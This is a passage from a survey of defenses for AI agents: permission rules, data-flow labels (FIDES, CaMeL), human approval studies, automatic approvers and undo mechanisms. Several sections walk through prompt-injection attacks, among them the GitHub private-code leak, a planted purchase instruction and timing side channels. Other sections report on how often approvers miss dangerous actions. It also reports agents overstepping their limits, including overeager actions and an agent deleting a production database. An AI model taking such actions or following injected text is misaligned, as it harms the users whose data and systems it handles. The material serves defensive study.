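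Users often leave such details open. Ma and colleagues divide AgentDojo's tasks into those that specify everything, those that leave a detail to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), and those that leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against GPT-4o mini without a defense, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of the cases where the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for all three, partly because it allowed only data-reading tools for many of the open-ended tasks. This restriction can also block what the user wanted done.

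Free text is harder to restrict than an amount. The Slack rule in Progent's example fixes the recipient but allows any message. Likewise, an agent that can open pull requests only on one public library can still paste the private billing code into a description. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, and Narisetty and colleagues propose testing them next.

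Rules written carefully by people can stop more attacks than rules written by a model. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent's model-written policies lowered attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the researchers' handwritten rules lowered it to zero. The attacks that got past the model-written policies used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, so whoever wrote the rules had to know which tools to trust. Writing rules by hand is reasonable for an agent that pays the same ten suppliers every month, but Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to do so for every possible request to a general assistant.

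A call's arguments don't show that the billing code in a pull request came from a private repository. CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from as the agent works. FIDES does this by labeling data by origin and secrecy.

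## Can tracking where data came from stop leaks?

An agent can leak private code by reading a private file and then opening a public pull request. A check that looks at each call separately can allow both, because the harm comes from the sequence. A system that records where text came from can block that pull request without banning either kind of call.

### Rules about dangerous combinations

A simpler approach is to consider only what an agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which he saw together in the GitHub attack.

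An agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. Any tool that makes a web request can leak data, and so can loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the route the data took. But a user who connects several tool servers may create a combination of abilities that allows a leak and that no single vendor can prevent.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that reads a stranger's email and can delete files may do harm without sending anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader set of properties:

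- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision. A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms has the first and third, so Meta would run its browser in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change production systems has the second and third, so it should read only text from trusted authors.

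In the GitHub attack, lockdown mode would have removed A, a token limited to the public repository would have removed B, and a read-only token would have removed C.

*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) praises the rule but objects that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent with no private data can still cause damage by changing things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but someone still has to decide which systems are sensitive. For example, a public repository holds no secrets, but bad code merged there can reach everyone who uses the project.

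Both rules are also coarse because they restrict a whole session regardless of what the agent does with the data. A developer who wants an agent to read strangers' bug reports, consult private code and propose a public fix needs all three properties. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit, such as background work where asking a person is impractical.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

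Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks actions that would break a rule about where the data may go. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two labels:

- **Trust.** Text is trusted if it comes from a source whose instructions the agent may follow, such as the user. Text that an attacker could have written is untrusted.
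- **Secrecy.** In the simplest version, text is either public or secret. A finer version lists the people who may read it.

When an agent combines two texts, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. With lists of readers, only people who may read both texts may read the result. If S(x) is the set of people who may read x, and an agent derives z from x and y, then

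S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y).

A language model's output takes its labels from everything in the model's context, because the system cannot track precisely which parts affected the output.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks two rules:

1. Untrusted data may not decide a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion.
2. Secret data may not reach anyone who lacks the right to read it. If D is the set of people who can read the destination, then D ⊆ S(a) must hold for any data a that the call sends there.

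Narisetty and colleagues relate the trust rule to a model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In that model, once a program reads less trustworthy data, it can no longer change data that is more trustworthy.

The trust rule would stop an injected instruction to delete a file, but the secrecy rule would not, because deleting a file leaks nothing. On its own, though, the trust rule would let an agent publish a secret at the user's request if the agent had read nothing untrusted. That can be the right result, since the owner of a secret may choose to publish it.

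Neither rule depends on how an attacker words an instruction. An agent that has read a polite request from a stranger gets the same untrusted label as one that has read an obvious attack. This is an advantage over filters, which have to recognize the attack.

### The GitHub attack with labels

Invariant Labs' attack breaks both rules in its last step. In the table, the contents of the private repositories count as trusted, on the assumption that only the developer can write to them.

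| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the model's context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about the open issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | The task begins |
| The server returns the issues, including the planted one | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed, because reading changes nothing |
| The server returns text from private repositories | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret | Allowed, because the text has not left the conversation |
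| The model requests a public pull request with that text | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret | Blocked by both rules |

GitHub already has the facts behind these labels, since it records who may push code to a repository and whether the repository is private.

A strict trust rule would also block a legitimate fix, because once the agent has read a stranger's bug report, its context is untrusted and it could no longer open a pull request. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, avoid this problem by allowing a call that sends data out if it satisfies either the trust rule or the secrecy rule. An agent that has read only public text could then open a public pull request, but the leak would be blocked because it breaks both rules. Merging the pull request should still require a trusted context, because the secrecy rule cannot detect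 bad code.

Tracking still blocks some legitimate work. If an agent reads a stranger's comment on a public library and then the private billing code that uses the library, its whole context is labeled untrusted and secret. It then cannot propose a public fix, even one that contains no billing code. Costa and colleagues mention research on identifying the messages that influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, which can justify a less strict label.

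A gateway between the host and its tool servers can enforce a cruder version without any change to the agent. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes one such gateway, SAMOS, and replays the GitHub attack. SAMOS labels tools instead of individual texts. After the agent reads a public issue, SAMOS treats the session as public and blocks the agent from reading a private repository. This stops the attack one step earlier than in the table, but it also stops an agent from consulting private code to understand a public bug report.

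A single label per tool does not suit `get_file_contents` in GitHub's server, which can read both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report which kind of repository it read or splitting it into two tools. Someone must also label every tool by hand as high or low in confidentiality. The replay is a single case study, so it does not show how often SAMOS would interrupt ordinary work.

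### CaMeL: a plan written before reading anything

Labels become less restrictive if the model that chooses the calls never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes how the models divide the work, an arrangement Willison had proposed earlier. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but does not read untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values.

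Suppose the developer asks an agent to summarize the open issues in a public repository and post the summary in the team's chat. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program. The program fetches the issues, asks the quarantined model to summarize them, and posts the result in the team's chat.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the issues in a variable. It attaches a record of where they came from and who may read them.
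3. The quarantined model reads the issues and writes the summary. A planted instruction to open private repositories has no effect on the program, which contains no such step.
4. The interpreter gives the summary the restrictions of the issues it came from. Before posting, it checks that the summary may go to the team's chat.

The fixed program protects the order of the steps, but an attacker can still influence the values in them. Suppose the developer instead asks the agent to send the file mentioned in the newest issue to the person who filed that issue. If an attacker files an issue that names a private file, the program would fetch that file and try to send it to the attacker, still following its plan. The interpreter can catch this because its record for the file does not list the attacker as a permitted reader.

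According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the units of text that providers usually charge for. Losing seven percentage points is modest for a banking agent that would otherwise follow instructions from strangers, but nearly tripling the cost of the model may matter more for a cheap, high-volume service.

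The threat model leaves out attacks that only change text. A hostile issue can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the interpreter would post it in the team's chat.

### FIDES: deciding when to look

In many tasks, the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds. Kolluri and colleagues write that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on the results that tools return. Microsoft's FIDES, presented by Costa and colleagues, lets its planning model choose one tool call at a time and gives it controlled ways to get information about those results.

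When a tool returns text that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also read the variable in full, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the rules restrict later calls based on that label.

The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

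1. The agent fetches the emails into variables.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no to the question of whether there is a meeting request.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The agent creates the event from that variable.

A hostile email can cause a false "yes" or fill in the wrong participants, but it cannot add a call that forwards the inbox. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction, so a developer can write a policy that lets it influence an action even though it comes from untrusted text. This exception to the trust rule would be a poor choice if the answer decided whether to send a large payment.

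#### What hiding and checking each contribute

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first figure in the table is the number of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged. The second is the simple average of task completion across the benchmark's four areas without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
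|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 50% |

Enforcing the rules stopped the attacks but also blocked some legitimate work. Hiding text in variables recovered part of that work, but hiding alone was not enough, because the planner could still read hostile text and follow its instructions.

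The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company deploying FIDES would have to choose labels without knowing which attacks to expect.

Many of the failed tasks were ones the trust rule is supposed to block. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depended on data the agent had to read first, such as a file of payment instructions. Other failures happened because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some failures should become less common as models improve.

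Kolluri and colleagues argue that these defenses, which hold an agent to strict rules, look worse than they are because they are usually compared with an undefended agent that never has to ask for permission. Real products often ask before consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

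Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1% of tasks. It builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid reading a variable when that would block a later step. On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia. The WASP tasks were easy for this design because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers wrote.

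### Tasks that change along the way

Open-ended tasks are harder for systems that fix a plan early. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks need longer tasks in changing environments, where an agent must revise its plan and the security policy must change with it. *AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark on which Progent prevented most of the agent's work, has such tasks.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its shopping tasks. A user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent finds the shirt in the order history and adds it to the cart, but then has to read recent emails to get a verification code for the checkout. One email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. Buying the pills looks like buying the shirt because both calls use the same tool and a valid product number. The calls differ in where the product number came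 from.

Their system records the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as tables in a database. A rule for this task requires the product number to match a row in the order history that contains the shirt. Ordinary code checks this before the purchase. If the check fails, the system blocks the call, reports which rule the call broke and tells the agent where to find a permitted value. The agent can then go on to buy the shirt.

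On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than without a defense. Across four benchmarks, the system cut the attack success rate from 30–74% to at most 14%. These results are strong because earlier defenses tended to lose either safety or usefulness on such tasks.

However, the rules were specific to each task. A language model drafted them from the request and the list of tools, guided by a few hand-written examples, and the researchers checked its drafts. Anyone deploying the system for arbitrary requests would need equally good rules for each one. Tracing a paragraph that a model has rewritten is also harder than matching a product number. In a coding example, the rule that keeps secret keys out of published files relies on a language model to detect them, so that part of the check is not deterministic.

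A system of labels cannot guarantee that any decisions left to models and people are right. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that labels are still valuable because they can narrow those decisions. FIDES does this in the calendar example, where the planner reads one word instead of three emails.

### What counts as a leak?

Noninterference, a strict definition of security, requires that nothing an outsider observes depend on the user's secrets. This would rule out almost any useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would violate it, even though the user wants to share them.

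Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let L(X) be the set of pairs of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending text to agent X and watching what it does. The real agent is relatively secure if

L(real agent) ⊆ L(reference agent).

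The injection "send your calendar" passes this test, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. If the agent also holds a password reset code, the injection "include the reset code" fails, because no genuine meeting request would make the reference agent reveal it.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A computer checked the proof and verdicts on 25 small example agents.

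Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, loses its ability to send messages, and then reads a secret. Between the first two steps, the agent can still send out anything private that was already in its memory. Meta's rule similarly allows an agent to browse the web and then give up communication before it opens internal systems in the same session. By Dongol's result, this is safe only if the agent has nothing private in memory when it starts browsing.

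The definition covers only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary agent that chooses each call as it goes. It also measures leaks but not usefulness or other harm, so a monitor that refused every call would satisfy it.

### Side channels

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. A side channel carries information through something other than a message's content, such as its timing or whether the agent sends it at all. Suppose an agent opens one public web page if a customer owes money and a different one if not. Neither request contains the customer's record, but whoever runs the pages can infer whether the customer owes money.

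Costa and colleagues state that FIDES guarantees secret data will not travel directly to a public destination, but does not stop an observer from inferring secrets from the order of the calls, their timing or the size of network packets. To prevent all such inferences, FIDES would essentially have to forbid any public action after the agent had read a secret, which would rule out many useful tasks.

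According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. The developers also discuss a timing channel, which their implementation reduces. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses examples from CaMeL to show that a guarantee based on tracking covers only the data flows that are tracked.

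Dongol shows how timing can reveal a secret even when the user has approved the exact text of a message:

1. The user approves a reply, and the monitor permits one message with exactly that text.
2. An injected instruction tells the agent to send a secret value immediately.
3. If the secret differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses the injected call, and the reply goes out at its usual time.
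4. If the secret is the same as the reply, the monitor permits the call, and the message goes out early.

An attacker who knows the usual timing learns whether the secret equals the reply. This is only one yes-or-no answer, but repeating such an attack may reveal more.

People can also extract secrets by giving an agent ordinary work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared page that mixes true and invented facts about someone. The attacker asks the agent to clean up the page, and the entries it refuses to delete reveal which facts are true. The agent writes nothing secret, and the request contains no prompt injection.

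Their defense, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, even if the model doesn't recognize a privacy question. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from this attack was 34.7% under an earlier defense and zero under FlowSeal. Across eight attacks, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0 and 3.3%. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, but that model doesn't see the attacker's conversation with the agent. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defenses, so these results don't show that FlowSeal would stop a hijacked agent.

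### Labels that are wrong or missing

All of these systems need correct labels when data first enters. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's message as trusted, but a user may paste in text that an attacker wrote. The malicious prompt that led Claude Code to send out cloud credentials arrived this way, so a labelling system would have marked it as trusted and the trust rule would have allowed the transfer. The secrecy rule could have blocked the transfer only if the file containing the credentials had the right label and the check covered the command that sent them.

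A missing label can have the same effect as a wrong one. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label one tool's output gives an attacker a way in.

Tracking where data came from also requires trustworthy tools. Kolluri and colleagues state that FIDES and CaMeL both trust tools and their descriptions. Neither system would have detected the blind copy that postmark-mcp added. If a hostile server puts instructions in a tool's description, the planner treats them as trusted text.

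Labels can also disappear when data leaves the system that tracks it. Suppose an agent summarizes a stranger's bug report and saves the summary in the developer's private repository. An ordinary text file has nowhere to record that part of it came from a stranger. If another agent later opens the file, its system may label the text as trusted because only the developer can write to that repository. The agent could then follow any of the stranger's instructions that survived in the summary.

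Secrecy labels have the same weakness. An agent may properly save a private report in a document that only the team can read. If someone later makes the document public, the agent's rules no longer control who reads the report.

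## What do human approval and reversible actions add?

Human approval can supply knowledge of what the user meant, which a sandbox, an access token and a fixed rule all lack. A user who agreed to pay a plumber $120 will recognize a request for $190 as wrong, even if it passes every automatic check. But approval only helps if the user reads the request, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Reversible actions limit the damage when nobody spots the problem in time.

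Users seem to want both human approval and reversible actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether an agent's action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could later work out what had happened.

### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. To learn whether people read the prompts, researchers have to plant bad requests and count how many of them users approve.

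Anthropic commissioned a test of human approval with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers who are.

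People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They approved a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time and a phone call to the airport 88% of the time.

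In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven excessive actions, and the participants approved them 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything", but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action.

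Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was buying $12 of travel insurance, which a user might want despite not having asked for it. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to judge commands. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the wording mattered.

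People also have trouble noticing that an agent is working against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with a compromised agent. With a static warning, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 25% when alerts interrupted their work. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

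*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 36 people programming with an agent, found that participants often missed silent defects while feeling confident, but readily spotted faulty work when a check failed. Misuse of granted access usually causes no visible failure, because the payment or upload succeeds.

### Reducing the number of prompts

A sandbox can make human approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. When Anthropic let Claude Code run commands inside a sandbox without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%.

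Users who get too many approval prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automatic approvers, in which a second model makes the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a request passes through one:

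1. Ordinary rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and errs on the side of blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. The model reasons carefully about each flagged action and makes the final decision.

The approver reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text that a stranger puts in a tool result therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

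In Anthropic's tests, the approver blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorized while trying to help. The 17% figure is imprecise because it reflects only about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The approver can also fail because it lacks information that a human reviewer has.

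*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the target or the risk. The approver let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. One reason is that its model doesn't check edits to project files, but the model also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check. A language model labeled the actions as dangerous or harmless, with some human checking, and people could disagree with those labels when a request is vague.

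Even so, an automatic approver can be better than a tired person. A later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. The testers caught only six that the approver had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised that to only 89.6%. But the danger was clear from the commands themselves, so the study doesn't show how much a person would add when the danger depends on what the user meant.

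OpenAI's approver for its coding agent Codex works together with a sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The approver allowed 713 of the other 720, and only three led to a question for the user. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code or send data out. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

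Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, compared agents with and without these approvers in July 2026. OpenAI's approver cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the newest Claude models with Anthropic's approver, but only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it, so the test shows little about what that approver adds.

If harmful actions are rare, most refusals will be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the approver has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic first reported. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about eight harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. Claude Code therefore returns each refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer method. It prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

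Automatic approval became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

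### What to ask about and what to show

Approval prompts are best reserved for actions that reach beyond the user's machine or are hard to reverse. UT Austin's course slides recommend letting an agent edit project files without asking, because version control can show and undo the edits, but requiring approval before it publishes code, comments on a pull request or deploys software. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends approval for steps that are ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope.

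The approval prompt also has to contain the facts that make a request wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Because of a planted instruction, the agent instead fills a file called report.csv with complete rows from the invoices. When it requests permission to send this file, the request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

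Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
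| The same facts, with the consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the auditor, the last kind of prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether the prompt showed the log or stated the consequence.

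The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one, so it suits an agent that asks a few times a day better than one that asks every minute. Bad requests are also much rarer in practice than in this study, so people may become less attentive.

Software that the model doesn't control should display the approval prompt. If the model writes the description, an attacker who steers it can make it write "Pay the plumber's invoice" above a transfer to the attacker's account. The host application can avoid this by taking the recipient and amount from the tool call and showing the user's original request beside them. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the arguments change after the user has reviewed them.

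### What an approval prompt leaves out

Even an accurate approval prompt shows only the call the agent makes, so the user can't see a field that the server adds later, such as the blind-copy recipient that postmark-mcp added to emails.

A command can also run code whose effects don't appear in the command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes, so the approval prompt would be identical in a project where it deletes only the build files and in one where it deletes the source code and the project's history.

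Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container before anyone approves it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command with the network disabled.
2. It records the changed files, the attempted connections, and any credentials the command read.
3. A model compares these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

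Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% on tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems tested. It blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper works because it can restore everything a command changed. It could not undo a payment or a post on GitHub, because a snapshot of the container does not include the outside service.

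MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a host could show that label in its approval prompt. But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that a host can't rely on these labels unless it trusts the server. The labels also don't specify how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what that costs or how long it stays possible. A user who sees "destructive" still doesn't know whether a mistake would be permanent.

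### Delays, staged changes and backups

An owner can undo a reversible action even if nobody recognized the request as harmful. Railway allowed users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. After an agent used the API to delete PocketOS's production database, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, according to Abdelwahab.

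Someone still has to notice the deletion within that time. A database deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone for good by Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend needs an alert that reaches someone at home. The delay protects the data only if the agent can't use its token to shorten it.

Railway's dashboard can also stage changes, collecting them in a list that the user reviews before any take effect. The user can discard one change and deploy the rest. This replaces many small approvals with one larger one, which people may take more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. An agent that can deploy the staged changes itself bypasses the review.

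Backups protect against more kinds of damage than delayed deletion does. A delay doesn't help if an agent fills a customer table with wrong values. The owner needs a copy from before the change, stored where the agent's token can't delete it. Railway's off-site copies served this purpose for PocketOS, and Railway now delays the deletion of ordinary backups too.

An agent with access to a production server deleted a TV show's finished season weeks before its release, erasing months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

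Developers often have to prepare an undo in advance, because a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, such as a copy of a database's tables and rows. The second performs the action, and the third is a script that can restore the earlier state. The system discards the saved copy once the agent's session commits its work, so this undo only covers mistakes found before then.

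### Which harms can the owner undo?

| Harm | Can the owner undo it? | What this requires | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Often | A delay, or a backup out of the agent's reach | Downtime and the loss of recent changes |
| Payment | Sometimes | A recipient or payment company that returns the money | Fees, or the loss of the whole amount |
| Disclosure | Never | Nothing can make a reader forget the text | Whatever the reader does with it |

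Payments are the least clear case. *CoAgent* treats them, like external email, as impossible to reverse "at any cost". *Task-State Governance* (2026) also classes completed financial settlements as irreversible, but it has a middle category for actions that a later action can make up for. A refund is one such later action, although the owner can't force an attacker to send one. The paper's system marks steps it cannot reverse so that users do not rely on an undo button that would fail.

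UT Austin's slides state that "disclosure has no undo". Restoring an earlier version of the files does not retrieve a key that an agent has already sent out. The owner can cancel a leaked key to stop further use and issue a new one, but cannot do the same for a medical record or a company's source code.

Software can make some of these actions reversible for a while by delaying them. A bank transfer or an email held for an hour can be canceled during that hour. The delay makes this more suitable for supplier payments than for conversations with customers.

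Whether an action can be undone helps determine where to use human approval. An agent can often delete data without asking if the deletion has a 48-hour delay and there is a separate backup. Sending private text to a new recipient should require approval every time, because the owner can't undo the disclosure.

### Records that can reveal misuse

After an incident, an investigator has to find out whether the user wanted the action. An ordinary log isn't enough to tell, because it records misuse of granted access as a successful, authorized call. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) notes that without a record of how the agent reached its decision, investigators also have trouble telling a prompt injection from the agent's own mistake.

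One useful test is to trace where a value in a tool call came from. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) describes this test for an agent's money transfers. The auditor looks for the destination account number in the user's messages, then in the outside documents the agent read before the transfer. If the number appears only in a stranger's email, the payment is suspicious, though the user may have asked the agent to pay the account in that email. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence because it shows only what the agent wrote.

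To support this kind of investigation, a system has to save more than the call and its result:

- **The request.** The user's exact words, stored separately from text that the agent read or wrote.
- **The sources.** The documents and tool results the agent had read before the call, with labels for who could have written them.
- **The authority.** The access token behind the call, identified without storing the secret itself.
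- **The decision.** The check that allowed the call, the version of its rules, and whether a person approved it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) propose records like this. The example in *Clawed and Dangerous* also includes a count of how many times the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it.

An investigator could use such records to distinguish the GitHub leak from a developer's decision to publish private code. The records would show that the user had asked only about open issues, that the agent had just read a stranger's issue, and that the text in the pull request came from private repositories.

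The agent must not be able to edit these records, or an attacker who steers it could erase the evidence. The records also contain private text, so they need protection from leaks. They can't show what a malicious server did after it received a call, so an investigator also needs logs from the outside service the server contacted.
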